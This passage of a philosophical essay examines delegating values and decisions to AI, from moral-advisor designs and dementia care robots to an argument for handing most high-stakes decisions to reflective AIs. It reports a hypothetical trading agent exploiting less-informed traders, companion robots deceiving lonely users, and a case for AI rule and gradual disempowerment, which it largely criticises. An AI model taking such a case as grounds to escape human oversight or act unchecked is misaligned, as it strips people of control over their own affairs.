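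An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, summarises their three conditions: the object must be reliably available, the person must endorse its contents automatically, and it must play an active part in the person's thinking. The assistant in Ruth's kitchen could meet all three. If it did, it would be part of her memory, so she would be consulting her own memory when it read her old letters back to her, rather than relying on someone else to keep her values for her.

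But Otto wrote his notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers noted that he had consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were unsure whether this was essential. For values, such acceptance seems essential. Ruth accepted what she wrote in her letters when she wrote it. She can't have accepted the assistant's summary that she is stubborn unless someone showed it to her, and a prediction that she would have forgiven her sister by now doesn't record anything she thought.

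Automatic endorsement causes trouble too, because a person who trusts a source automatically has stopped checking it. The anonymous draft describes an investor whose AI trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like her own, so she approves its strategies and overrides none. Under competitive pressure, the agent has started to exploit less-informed traders in thinly traded securities. She may even see these trades, but nothing prompts her to think of them as wrong. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a real tension, since the closer an assistant comes to being part of Ruth's mind, the less likely she is to supervise it as a delegate.

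A notebook also stays as its owner left it. *Disruption, technology and the question of (artificial) identity* (Babushkina and Votsis, 2021) describes people who work so closely with a device on mental tasks that changing the device disrupts their own agency. The paper argues that this vulnerability justifies protecting what it calls artificial identity. If the company behind Ruth's assistant replaced the software, the assistant could give her a different account of her own past. The extended mind argument gives her a strong complaint against the company, but a paper copy of the letters would protect her better.

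### Two designs for a moral adviser

Some philosophers have proposed machines that would directly help people make moral choices. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, begin with everyday examples. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go. Someone who cares about animals buys eggs because of the picture on the box. These people already have the values they need and lack only time and information.

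The user first tells the adviser which moral criteria to apply. Few people have a moral theory ready, so the adviser can instead ask what they think is right in various situations, work out rules from the answers, and store them. When a choice comes up, it gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit the user's criteria. A Catholic could pick a version that Catholic experts had set up. Partners could share their settings, so that someone would not book a steakhouse for a vegetarian partner. Giubilini and Savulescu would also add "moral filters" that limit which criteria the adviser accepts, and would keep it from advising anyone to kill or steal. The user can always reject the advice.

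Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think users have too little to do if they only give a machine their values and then accept or reject its answer. They don't need to understand how their values led to that answer. If the machine broke down, they might decide little better than they did before using it. The machine also wouldn't encourage users to question their values.

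The assistant Lara and Deckers propose has no stored list of values. The user proposes an answer first, and the assistant questions it, as Socrates questioned the people he met. It checks whether the facts support the answer, whether a key word has more than one meaning, and whether the reasoning is consistent. It might also warn that the user is too tired to decide well. The user makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers point to earlier teaching software about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. The program repeatedly asked users whether the doctors should comply, and between questions it showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother and his doctor. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their capacity to reflect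 and decide for themselves.

Suppose Ruth's grandson asks her for £5,000 to clear a gambling debt and begs her not to tell his mother. Ruth has £12,000 in savings. Months ago she told an AI adviser of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu propose that she puts honesty first, then helping her family, then keeping enough money for her own care. The adviser looks up her balance, the price of a carer and the usual guidance on gambling debts, then ranks her options. The first is to pay £2,000 straight to the lender and tell her daughter. The second is to lend her grandson the full amount openly. The last is to lend it in secret, which the adviser flags as a breach of honesty, her highest value.

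Lara and Deckers's assistant would begin by asking Ruth what she means to do. She says she will lend her grandson all of it, because family should help one another. The assistant asks what makes her think he will repay her, and whether keeping quiet is dishonest if her daughter never asks. It mentions that she slept badly and could wait until tomorrow to decide. Then it asks whether her rule about family also covers her sister. It makes no recommendation, and Ruth may finish the conversation with more doubts about the quarrel than about the loan. Once she has decided, the assistant can help her act, for example by suggesting how to raise the decision with her grandson.

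### How Ruth could tell that the adviser does better

Raz accepts that people under an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate. Someone who cannot form a reliable belief that an adviser meets Raz's conditions follows the adviser haphazardly, even if the advice happens to be right. Raz asks for only as much inquiry as the matter's importance warrants, so Ruth doesn't have to investigate every adviser fully. She can compare electricity bills and use a blood test to check whether her dose is working.

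The loan is harder to judge. In a year Ruth will know whether her grandson repaid her and whether her savings lasted, but no later event will show whether she was right to put honesty above keeping his secret. Placani raises two doubts of this kind about Raz's theory. People may be unable to settle whether they are following their reasons better, because what those reasons require is vague. They may also have no common scale for weighing getting a matter right against deciding it for themselves. Both doubts apply far more to Ruth's promises than to her pills.

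Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a related difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem. If the adviser applies Ruth's own standards and she judges its advice by those same standards, her approval proves very little. They reply that people can assess an external device more easily than their own dispositions, and that its answers will sometimes surprise them into thinking again, but they admit that this does not solve the problem.

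A defender of delegation can retreat to the smaller claim that the adviser need only be better than Ruth at working out what her values imply, not at knowing what matters. She could test this by giving it old dilemmas that she settled to her own satisfaction and asking it to show its steps wherever its answers differ from hers. If it caught a few of her mistakes this way, she could reasonably trust it, at least with similar questions. But the test assumes her ranking of values, so it gives her no grounds for letting the adviser change that ranking.

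The Socratic assistant would still influence Ruth, although it seems to avoid the problem by claiming no authority and letting her judge each question as it comes. Lara and Deckers expect people to find its reasoning harder to resist than a human adviser's, because people trust machines with a good record. They count this as an advantage, and suggest giving the assistant a personality like the user's to increase that trust. That trust also means the assistant could steer Ruth by its choice of questions, without ever stating a verdict she could reject.

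Whole societies have even more trouble telling whether an authority does better. Kirby points out that Raz is inconsistent about whether people must be able to recognise a legitimate authority. Raz says they must when he defends self-reliance, but when he writes about politics he says that a government acting on true beliefs about what is good can have authority over citizens who will never accept those beliefs. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose between these positions. Suppose a ministry's software weighed the claims of old and young more justly than parliament did, on grounds that half the country rejected after careful thought. On Raz's political view, the software might have authority over the people who rejected its grounds, but they could hardly call the arrangement self-government.

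### Values that stop changing

The adviser that ranked Ruth's options would never have mentioned her sister. It applied what she had told it months before, and it would apply the same settings next year unless something prompted her to review them. Lara and Deckers fear that people already reluctant to change their values will become more reluctant once a reliable machine keeps basing its advice on those values.

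Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the advice itself can prompt people to revise their principles. A user who tells the adviser to do the most good might hear that she should give half her income to charity. She could decide that a third is enough and soften her principle, or conclude that she never really held it. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements the search for *reflective equilibrium*.

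This works when the advice feels wrong to Ruth. An adviser that knew her well would seldom give such advice, so the better its advice suited her, the longer her values would go without review. Its makers could partly solve this by making her settings expire every few months unless she restated them. They could also combine the two designs, so that the adviser questioned her ranking before applying it. Neither remedy is technically difficult, but both make the product more tiresome to use.

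People sometimes delegate in order to keep a value fixed. The patient with bipolar disorder wants her instructions to stay the same during an episode because she expects her judgement to fail. If Ruth tells the adviser one evening that she no longer cares about honesty, the illness could be the cause, or she could have learned something from sixty years of telling people the truth. An adviser that always kept her old ranking, or always updated it, would therefore sometimes be wrong. Somebody who knows her should ask her again on a better day.

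### Terms that Ruth could set

Ruth can hand over tasks and most decisions on these terms. She cares more about having the right tariff than about choosing it herself, and she or her daughter can check the bill. Raz's independence condition still makes some exceptions. If Ruth enjoys choosing her grandchildren's presents and sees it as part of being a grandmother, an assistant that chose better presents would not help her.

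She can delegate less of her value judgements. She can ask the assistant what her own principles imply about the loan, or have it question her until she is clearer. But she has no good reason to let it decide how much honesty matters, since she cannot tell whether it judges that better than she does. Similarly, she can delegate only part of the upkeep of her values. The assistant can store the letters and ask her about them, but any revision needs her agreement.

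These terms depend on Ruth being able to check the work. Once she stops reading the letters she signs, she no longer has grounds to trust the next one, however good it is. While she is well, she could write a Ulysses contract for that stage, setting out what the assistant may keep doing, who will check it in her place, and which questions nobody should answer for her by prediction, such as whether she has forgiven her sister. Her daughter would then supervise the assistant on terms Ruth had written, though whether Ruth should be able to cancel them later is a separate question. Someone without a daughter would need to find someone else to check the work, or hand over less.

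## The case that people depend on others to remain themselves

The arguments for looking after one's own values and for delegating part of the work both begin with a woman who runs her own life and decides how much of it to hand over. Care ethicists, who base moral philosophy on relationships of care rather than agreements between strangers, think few lives look like that for long. Eva Feder Kittay, who raised a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that political philosophers had pictured society as a bargain among independent adults. Everyone starts life dependent on somebody, and many people end it that way, but this picture leaves out anyone too young, ill or old to bargain, along with the people who look after them.

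Kittay adds that looking after someone makes the carer dependent too. Ruth's daughter has fewer hours for paid work and less freedom to put her own interests first, so she needs support from others. Kittay calls this principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The principle gives much more support to having a machine do the laundry while the daughter sits with Ruth than to the reverse.

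### What relationships do for autonomy

Relational autonomy is a family of views, several of which the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in a book in 2000. John Christman and Joel Anderson have developed others. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) finds a causal and a constitutive claim in this work. The causal claim is that other people shape how a person decides, as Ruth's sister did by arguing with her for sixty years. The constitutive claim is that relationships are part of what autonomy is, so nobody could fully describe Ruth's autonomy without mentioning other people. Anderson, for instance, thinks that someone unwilling to give others reasons for what they do isn't acting autonomously at all.

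Which claim is right affects whether a machine could take a person's place in these relationships. If relationships only cause autonomy, anything that had the same effects on Ruth would do just as well, so an assistant that questioned her as sharply as her sister might keep her judgement sound. If relationships are part of autonomy, it also matters who or what they are with.

Christman has pointed out a problem with the constitutive claim. If autonomy requires good relationships, then people in bad ones may count as unable to govern themselves, and others may feel entitled to overrule them.

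Kropf thinks a relational account of autonomy suits dementia better than one based on whether a person endorses her own desires on reflection, since by that test Ruth would lose a little autonomy every month. He thinks the people who know her can make up for part of the loss by working out what she wants, acting on it, and taking responsibility for the decision by giving reasons for it. Some legal systems recognise a version of this as supported decision-making.

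### Lindemann on holding

The American philosopher Hilde Lindemann describes a more intimate kind of help in *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia* (2009). She describes an identity as a representation of a self, made up of many stories about the acts, experiences, relationships and commitments that matter most in a person's life. The person tells some of these stories, and other people tell the rest. *Holding* someone in their identity means treating them in accordance with those stories.

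Families start giving a child an identity before birth, when they borrow a crib or knit clothes for someone they already regard as a daughter or a grandson. A young child can't yet dispute what others say about her, so their stories form her first identity. They use some stories about her past to explain who she is and others to suggest what she might do in the future. As she grows up, she contributes more stories of her own and rejects some of her family's. Relatives who do this well drop the stories that no longer fit and find new ones. Even so, she will sometimes lose her sense of who she is, perhaps because other children have been calling her names, and then her family has to remind her by the way they treat her.

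People with dementia need this constantly. Lindemann describes a grandmother, a bossy, funny woman with long red fingernails, who used to scratch her grown son's head after supper. She develops dementia and moves to a nursing home, which she thinks is another woman's house. Her granddaughter visits and paints her nails red again, and her son plays her his guitar. Both treat her as the woman they know, without reciting her biography to her.

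Lindemann sets three conditions for holding someone in their identity well. The stories we tell about them must be true, since nobody can hold a man in the identity of a doctor if he has never studied or practised medicine. The stories must be in proportion, so we should not describe a colleague as a liar because of one lie. And they must leave the person room to change. A teenager may really be a slob, but his parents should allow for the chance that he will reform.

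Leaving room for a person with dementia to change often means allowing for loss. A woman may have to help her sister, who always dressed beautifully, accept a more relaxed standard of dress. Lindemann makes an exception for people who can no longer interact with anyone. In her view, only backward-looking stories fit them, and relatives who keep talking about a miraculous recovery are holding them badly.

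Ruth's assistant meets some of these conditions better than others. She probably is stubborn, but putting stubbornness first in a description of her may give it too much weight. Reporting that she would want her sister at the funeral also leaves out anything the two of them might do before then.

People with dementia can hold others as well. On the last day of the visit, the grandmother knows only that her visitors are family. She calls her son by three different names, asks him to sit down, scratches his head, and then combs his hair flat again. Lindemann compares this with Joan Tronto's four marks of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The grandmother is attentive, but she doesn't know whom she is attending to and can't take his point of view. Lindemann calls the grandmother's holding clumsy rather than wrongful. She still thinks it has great moral worth,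 because it expresses how much the grandmother values her son and draws on everything they have been through together.

Judging when relatives are holding someone wrongly is harder. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lindemann's later book *Holding and Letting Go* compares identity to a part in an improvised play, which the actors keep going by following one another's cues. Lindemann suggests checking people's stories about someone against what that person does. The reviewer replies that actions can be read in several ways, especially when illness is changing how someone behaves. If Ruth has been reserved all her life and starts hugging her neighbours, her daughter could put it down to the disease, or to relief at no longer having to be reserved. Lindemann also thinks that holding can mean keeping someone in an identity that person has let go of, so a grieving family could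 easily make a mistake.

### Objects that remember

Lindemann mentions in passing that homes, pets, rituals and favourite shirts also hold people in their identities. Heersmink (2022) builds an account on this idea in *Preserving Narrative Identity for Dementia Patients*. He follows the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who argues that the story a person can tell about their own life makes them who they are. People make that story from memories, and Heersmink argues that memory is often spread across a brain and the things around it. When Ruth looks at a holiday photograph, it may supply details that her brain no longer stores, and she puts the memory together from both. Clark and Chalmers made a similar argument about the address in Otto's notebook, but Heersmink applies it to who a person is.

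He concludes that this matters morally, because if Ruth's belongings are part of her memory, anyone who clears out her flat damages her memory as well as her surroundings. He cites Daniel Dennett's suggestion that taking people with dementia out of their homes could be as devastating as brain surgery.

Many of the tools he recommends are simple. A *life story book* collects photographs, letters and tickets in the order of a person's life. Mary, an 80-year-old with moderate dementia, made one from her wedding album and old telegrams, and recalled so much about her late husband that her sister could hardly believe it. Some care homes put a glass cabinet of mementoes beside each resident's door. The cabinet helps the resident remember, and it also helps the staff sustain the resident's identity by showing them that the frail person in the room has had a career and a family.

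Heersmink also speculates about more ambitious systems. Sensors around a home could detect a patient's low mood, and the system could respond with music or photographs and learn which worked best. A robot might reminisce with the patient. This proposal is more feasible than it was in 2022 because chatbots can now hold such a conversation.

But a system that learned what cheered Ruth up would soon stop showing her letters from the year of the quarrel. Even if everything it showed her were true, her story would be out of proportion. A daughter making a life story book could also leave out the quarrel, but Ruth could object while they were choosing the pictures. She would never see what the system had left out.

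### What Kropf expects of robots

Kropf says that robots could, up to a point, do the first two of the three things he expects of the people around someone with dementia. A robot can pick up a resident's wish, such as to use the toilet, and tell a nurse. It can also act on the wish by going with the resident, although the models he discusses can't support someone who is walking. Robots also don't lose patience. Carers in one of the studies he cites said that a person with dementia may ask the same question a hundred times, and a person who gets curt answers may eventually stop asking. Kropf limits his claims to early dementia, because later on people need physical help that these robots can't give and may be unable to interact with them.

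One of his weaker arguments is that robots can be more objective than human carers because they have no goals of their own. The robot may have no goals, but the company that programmed it does, and they may include keeping Ruth talking.

He is more cautious about responsibility. On one view, a robot only follows its program and cannot justify anything. On another, which he finds quite plausible, a robot offers something that works as a justification when it tells a nurse that it took Ms X for a walk because she wanted one. The nurse can use that information, but if Ms X fell on the walk, the nurse would have to explain to the family why anyone had thought it safe.

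### The all-robot care home

The best-known argument against care robots comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow. Their paper *In the hands of machines?* (2006) describes an imagined care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who meet only one another, their families and community workers. The Sparrows consider this obviously a dystopia.

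They also object that robots could reduce human contact. They expect care homes under financial pressure to replace staff with robots, even if the robots were meant to help the staff. They point out that an isolated person may look forward to a cleaner's visit, so automating even the cleaning could deprive that person of company.

The Sparrows' other objection is that companion robots deceive people. A lonely resident who wants someone to be pleased to see her feels better when a robot acts pleased, but only because she falsely believes that it is. The Sparrows think it unethical to offer people this imitation in place of real company. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) argues that we should judge the all-robot home by objective elements of welfare, chiefly respect and recognition, rather than by happiness. He thinks it would be a dystopia even if everyone in it were content.

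Coeckelbergh, in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, agrees that nobody should leave old people without human carers, but thinks the Sparrows have misidentified the danger. He worries about disengagement, in which technology requires so little of people that they lose touch with their surroundings and each other. A television can have this effect, or it can bring a family together in one room. The robotic seal Paro has prompted care-home residents to talk to one another about it. On deception, he says that carers have to consider what a person can understand, and that this may sometimes mean deceiving them without doing wrong. He also denies that robots put people in a fake world, because people who talk through screens are still in contact with each other, and future residents will have lived that way for decades.

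This answers the complaint about fake worlds better than it answers the Sparrows' main point, which is about the false belief that the machine cares. A lifetime with computers might protect people from that belief, but dementia can remove that protection. Ruth may know on Monday that the voice in her kitchen is software and forget by Thursday.

Still, comfort doesn't have to depend on a false belief. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give the example of a child who feels less alone in bed with a worn-out cuddly toy. It would be odd to accuse the toy of deceit. They call this effect *presence* and think a robot can produce it too, though they say presence alone falls well short of care. Bang Chun-ja, the South Korean woman who prefers her AI doll to people, may know perfectly well that it is a machine.

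The charge of deception therefore seems fair against only some features of these machines. A speaker that tells Ruth it missed her encourages a false belief, and its makers could remove that line without affecting the pill reminders. Removing it would not address the Sparrows' first objection, since a machine that deceives no one can replace a cleaner just as easily.

### Whose wishes come first

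Sorell and Draper worked on a European project to adapt a household robot for frail people living alone. They list six values the robot should serve: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They normally put autonomy first, even before safety. If someone would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame, the robot should let her turn off its reminders about the frame. It should not report on her to her family or let visitors in without her permission. Her children should have no more say over whether she sees a friend they distrust than they would if she were forty.

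Sorell and Draper separate autonomy from independence, as Kittay might wish, although their view may sound like the individualism that care ethicists reject. For example, a sailor who needs a shipping company to employ him has still chosen for himself to go to sea. Sorell and Draper also consider the objection that they overlook how much carers give up, and reply that the burden of proof should usually fall on carers who want a veto.

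Relational accounts need a rule of this kind. Kropf argues that a robot that stops someone from falling out of a chair can strengthen her relational autonomy, even if she objects. This argument makes it too easy to describe overruling a person as helping her. Sorell and Draper have the better answer while Ruth can still weigh the risk. But they wrote their rule for people with nearly all their mental abilities, so it stops applying at about the stage when Ruth starts to need holding.

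### What carers lose

Caring also affects the people who do it. Vallor's argument that caring has moral value for carers appears again in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, by Voinea and Wangmo (2025). They draw on her later work to explain how care trains empathy. A carer has to recognise another person's pain, feel something about it and respond suitably. They add that care can give people a sense of purpose. It can also exhaust them until they stop feeling much, which some researchers call empathy fatigue. Voinea and Wangmo therefore want designers to build robots that relieve carers without taking over the parts of the job that make it worth doing.

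Ruth faces a further loss if her daughter stops. The daughter knows her mother partly from cooking her lunch and hearing her complain about it. If she hands over the lunches, her stories about Ruth will gradually go out of date. In a year or two she may have to ask the assistant what her mother is like now, and she will find it hard to notice when the assistant is wrong.

However, human carers often fail to recognise the people in their care. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, draws on more than 500 days of observation by a research team in hospitals in England and Wales. The team found no malpractice. But when a patient got out of bed to use the toilet, staff might tell her that she didn't need to, because she was wearing a pad. They would raise the bed rails, and when she tried to climb over, they would take this as evidence that she was irrational. This was so common that staff called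 such patients "climbers". When a healthcare assistant organised a horse-racing game on a console for three men with dementia, senior nurses reprimanded the assistant, and a doctor insisted that the men go back to bed.

Boddington thinks these wards show how AI could go wrong, though she isn't opposed to it. A sensor can record that a patient left her bed at three in the morning, but someone still has to work out whether she was wandering or wanted the toilet, and staff who expect wandering will interpret the data that way. Boddington also doubts that automation will necessarily give nurses more time to talk to patients. On these wards, talking did not count as a task and did not appear in the records, so any time machines saved could easily go to other tasks.

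### What holding requires

The wards are a reason not to assume that only humans can hold someone, or that every human will. It helps to ask what Ruth's daughter and sister bring to holding her that the assistant might lack.

They know her, but in a sense the assistant does too, because it has years of her letters and can find any of them in a second. It could probably tell a new care worker more about Ruth than her daughter could in an afternoon. But the letters give a lopsided picture of her life, because people write about some parts of their lives and not others. Ruth wrote pages about the quarrel and perhaps never mentioned that she and her sister used to sing while they washed up. With corrections from people who were there, a machine could still supply most of this knowledge.

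Sharing a past with someone involves more than knowing about it. The sister grew up in the house they quarrelled over and lived through what happened there. When she tells Ruth that their mother would have laughed at the pair of them, she is speaking about her own mother. The assistant can store an account of those years, but it took no part in them. It does have several years of conversations with Ruth, which are a kind of shared history, and a very good nurse can hold a patient she met last week. So a shared past makes holding much richer, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary.

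Answerability is harder to do without. If Ruth's daughter tells a doctor that her mother hates hospitals, the doctor can ask how she knows and the sister can disagree. If the daughter is wrong, she has wronged her mother and has to live with that. The assistant can produce the letter it relied on, which many relatives could not do, but it cannot take responsibility for having read the letter correctly. Its makers could accept legal liability, but they have never met Ruth. So someone who knows her has to check what the assistant says about her and be willing to say it in their own name.

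This leaves open whose recognition counts. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, argued in a post for the technology think tank IEET that people have no direct access to each other's inner lives and judge one another by behaviour. He concluded that a robot behaving just as a good carer does could do everything a good carer does. He did not expect such robots soon, and thought that for now robots would mostly complement human relationships.

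Danaher is right that Ruth can't look inside her daughter's head, but Ruth has forty years of her daughter's behaviour to go on, and in that time her daughter could have stayed away and sometimes did. A visit means something to Ruth partly because her daughter gave up an evening for it. The assistant greets whoever is in the kitchen, so Ruth can't learn from its greeting how much she matters to anyone. Perhaps a future machine will have a life of its own, with other things it would rather be doing, and then its company might count for more. On the causal view of relational autonomy, the present assistant may still do Ruth a lot of good, but on the constitutive view it doesn't give her part of what she needs.

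It also can't receive anything from her. The grandmother in Lindemann's story could no longer say who her son was, but she could still comb his hair, and he had reason to be glad of it. Ruth might enjoy combing a doll's hair, and that is no reason to take the doll away, but if the doll is all she has, nobody else benefits from her kindness.

The assistant is most useful to Ruth, then, when it helps other people sustain her identity. It can remind her sister of a birthday, or spend ten minutes telling a new care worker about Ruth's history before the first visit. Someone with no family left needs that care worker more than a better assistant, but is also less likely to have anyone who will insist that a care worker be provided.

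## The case for handing decisions to wiser machines

Ruth has had reason to keep the final say over her promises partly because nobody could show that the assistant judged such matters better than she did. Some writers expect machines to eventually judge both moral and factual questions better than any human, and think people should then let them decide. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes this argument in detail in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

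The essay is about governments and the far future. It argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, and that these AIs should do moral philosophy and change their values in response to good arguments. Someone could reject the first claim and still accept the second, reasoning that if machines are going to take over anyway, reflective ones would be better.

### Virtue, competence and speed

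Bentham's Bulldog expects machines to decide better than people for three reasons, the first of which is virtue. Evolution didn't select for morality, so people have only modest amounts of compassion and honesty, whereas developers can aim for those traits directly. He thinks AIs are already kinder and more reflective than most people. He would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, although he says Claude isn't yet coherent enough for the job. But sensible answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how anyone would behave in office, since many politicians also sound reasonable in interviews.

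His second reason is that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, might handle some problems much better than a parliament could. For example, future societies may have to divide up the resources of space without wasting them in a race to claim them, or stop small groups from using new weapons to destroy whole civilisations.

The third argument is that some threats may require a faster response than any person could give. This is a good reason to let machines act in emergencies, but not to let them choose what to protect. An airbag inflates automatically in a crash, but people decided beforehand that drivers' lives were worth saving.

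### Moral error

The argument from virtue depends on how badly people judge moral questions without help. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society avoided oppressive discrimination, needless wars and routine torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. One such mistake may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. In the future, people might also create huge numbers of *digital minds*, conscious beings that run on computers, and ignore their suffering.

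He doubts that good advice would be enough to prevent this. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change what they do. He thinks they would probably ignore an AI that told them wild animals mattered a great deal.

He also thinks that even small moral mistakes could waste most of the future's potential value. For example, two theories about which populations are best can disagree about whether adding people is good. *Totalism* adds up everyone's well-being. A *critical-level* theory first subtracts a threshold from each person's well-being, so a life counts as an improvement only if it scores above that threshold. If the threshold is 10 and a civilisation creates a trillion people whose lives each score 5, the result is a gain of 5 trillion under totalism but a loss of 5 trillion under the critical-level theory. A civilisation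 that chose the wrong theory could therefore spend its resources making things worse.

Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, someone directs the world's resources according to the right values. In the second, someone directs them according to a compromise among reasonable values. In the third, nobody directs them towards any particular moral goal, which he expects if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the second is worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second, so human control would lose more than 99% of the possible value. His estimate assumes that people won't aim at a good future themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from a similar view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, but warns against concluding that a great future is very unlikely. It gives the example of aircraft,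 which are common because people set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

### Machines that change their minds

An AI could instead preserve the values people hold now. Bentham's Bulldog finds this frightening, because if the ancient Egyptians had done the same, they would have forced their values on everyone since. If values are left alone, he expects them to drift over long periods towards whatever spreads best, which need not be good or resemble anything people now believe. He would rather have careful reflection guide the change.

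He wants the machines to find and follow objective moral truths, if there are any. If there are none, he wants them to work out what people would believe after ideal reflection and give each view a share of the votes in an imaginary parliament. In his example, totalists get 50% of the votes, critical-level theorists get 20%, and the other 30% go to people with person-affecting views, who typically see no moral reason to create extra happy people.

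He sets six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

| Condition | What people should look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden plans, from their behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from tools that examine their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and some views that people don't share; surveys of philosophers and benchmarks could test for skill |
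| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising their values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before they take over most of them |
| Testing | Success with smaller jobs, such as running a company, then a period in which people make the major decisions with AI advice |

One route he favours looks much like gradual disempowerment, except that the machines would have moral scruples. He thinks people could still apply the conditions during a gradual handover, because it would include some distinct steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system.

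A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter saw a conflict between the first two conditions. If human values are badly wrong, an AI that discovers this would seem to be misaligned with humans. Developers could avoid the conflict by training the AI to seek what is right, since it could then disagree with them and still be aligned with that aim. But they would have trouble distinguishing an AI that had found a moral truth from one whose training had gone wrong, because both would report that people were mistaken.

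### Keeping the solar system

Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise to people who dislike having machines in charge. Humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks both sides could get most of what they want, because nearly all resources are far away and most people care mainly about what happens near Earth. A commenter on *There are two moral worldviews*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly asks whether an ordinary person cares about anything outside the solar system.

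This would leave people in charge of their own pensions, hospitals and disputes. Bentham's Bulldog admits it would also leave them free to make terrible mistakes close to home, but he thinks that is worth accepting for the sake of better values elsewhere. He also concedes that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. It is also unclear how humans could enforce the agreement, since the other side would control almost everything else and be far more intelligent.

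### Does knowing better give anyone a right to rule?

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most people would lose their say over the largest decisions. He thinks it plausible that taking part in government matters only for its results. People already hand power to representatives and stop children from voting, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop.

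The political philosopher David Estlund draws a different lesson from medicine. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people have a right to rule because they know best. His reply is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to religion. If being right were enough, people could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by settling whether Catholic doctrine was true.

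Estlund thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones, but it need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious. An AI that governed by totalism would fail this test because, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, philosophers who have spent their lives on such questions still disagree about them.

Jason Brennan defends *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best, against Estlund. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* explains that Brennan thinks rule by well-informed people is at least less unjust than letting everyone vote. Incompetent voters may have no right to rule over others, even if expertise gives nobody that right. This weakens the case for democracy, but it doesn't show who should have power instead.

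It is less clear how well these objections apply to machines. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that most of the popular ones do not. Estlund worries in part that rule by experts ranks some citizens above others, whereas an AI could outrank everybody equally. But citizens would still have to agree on which AI to obey. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many outlooks, people have reason to follow different experts or none, so no expert gains general authority. *AI rule* rejects government by machine on different grounds, arguing that it gives a people too little chance to build up a record of moral achievement together. If a country ended an injustice because an AI ordered it to, it would have a better law, but its citizens would have done little to bring that about.

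Defenders of machine rule could borrow an idea from Estlund himself, which he calls *normative consent*. He holds that someone who refuses an authority still has a duty to obey it if refusing was wrong. Defenders might argue that it would be wrong to refuse a much wiser ruler. Estlund uses the idea to defend democracy, because he suspects that reasonable people could not all agree that an undemocratic system would serve justice better. His theory might allow a handover if machines governed so well that no reasonable person doubted them, but the approval of a panel of philosophers would fall far short of that agreement.

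Agreement may also be harder to reach when people cannot follow their rulers' reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Voters can judge an elected representative because they can usually work out what she was trying to do and whether she did it. They may be unable to do this with a superintelligence, so representation is a poor model for rule by one. *Liberalism Forever* instead argues that democratic governments and market economies will remain the best way to manage the far future, even with advanced AI and settlements in space.

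### Votes for digital minds

In another reply to the complaint about disenfranchisement, Bentham's Bulldog says he expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. If those minds deserve political rights, keeping humans in control would disenfranchise almost everybody. He adds that AI rule could benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a vote, if AIs were more likely than humans to take digital minds' interests seriously.

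This is a different argument from the one about wisdom, and the two are hard to combine. If digital minds deserve a vote because decisions affect their lives, they deserve it whether or not they are wise, just as humans do. Requiring them to meet the six conditions first would be like requiring human voters to pass a philosophy exam. If they do have to meet the conditions, their claim to power rests on expertise, and Estlund's objection applies again.

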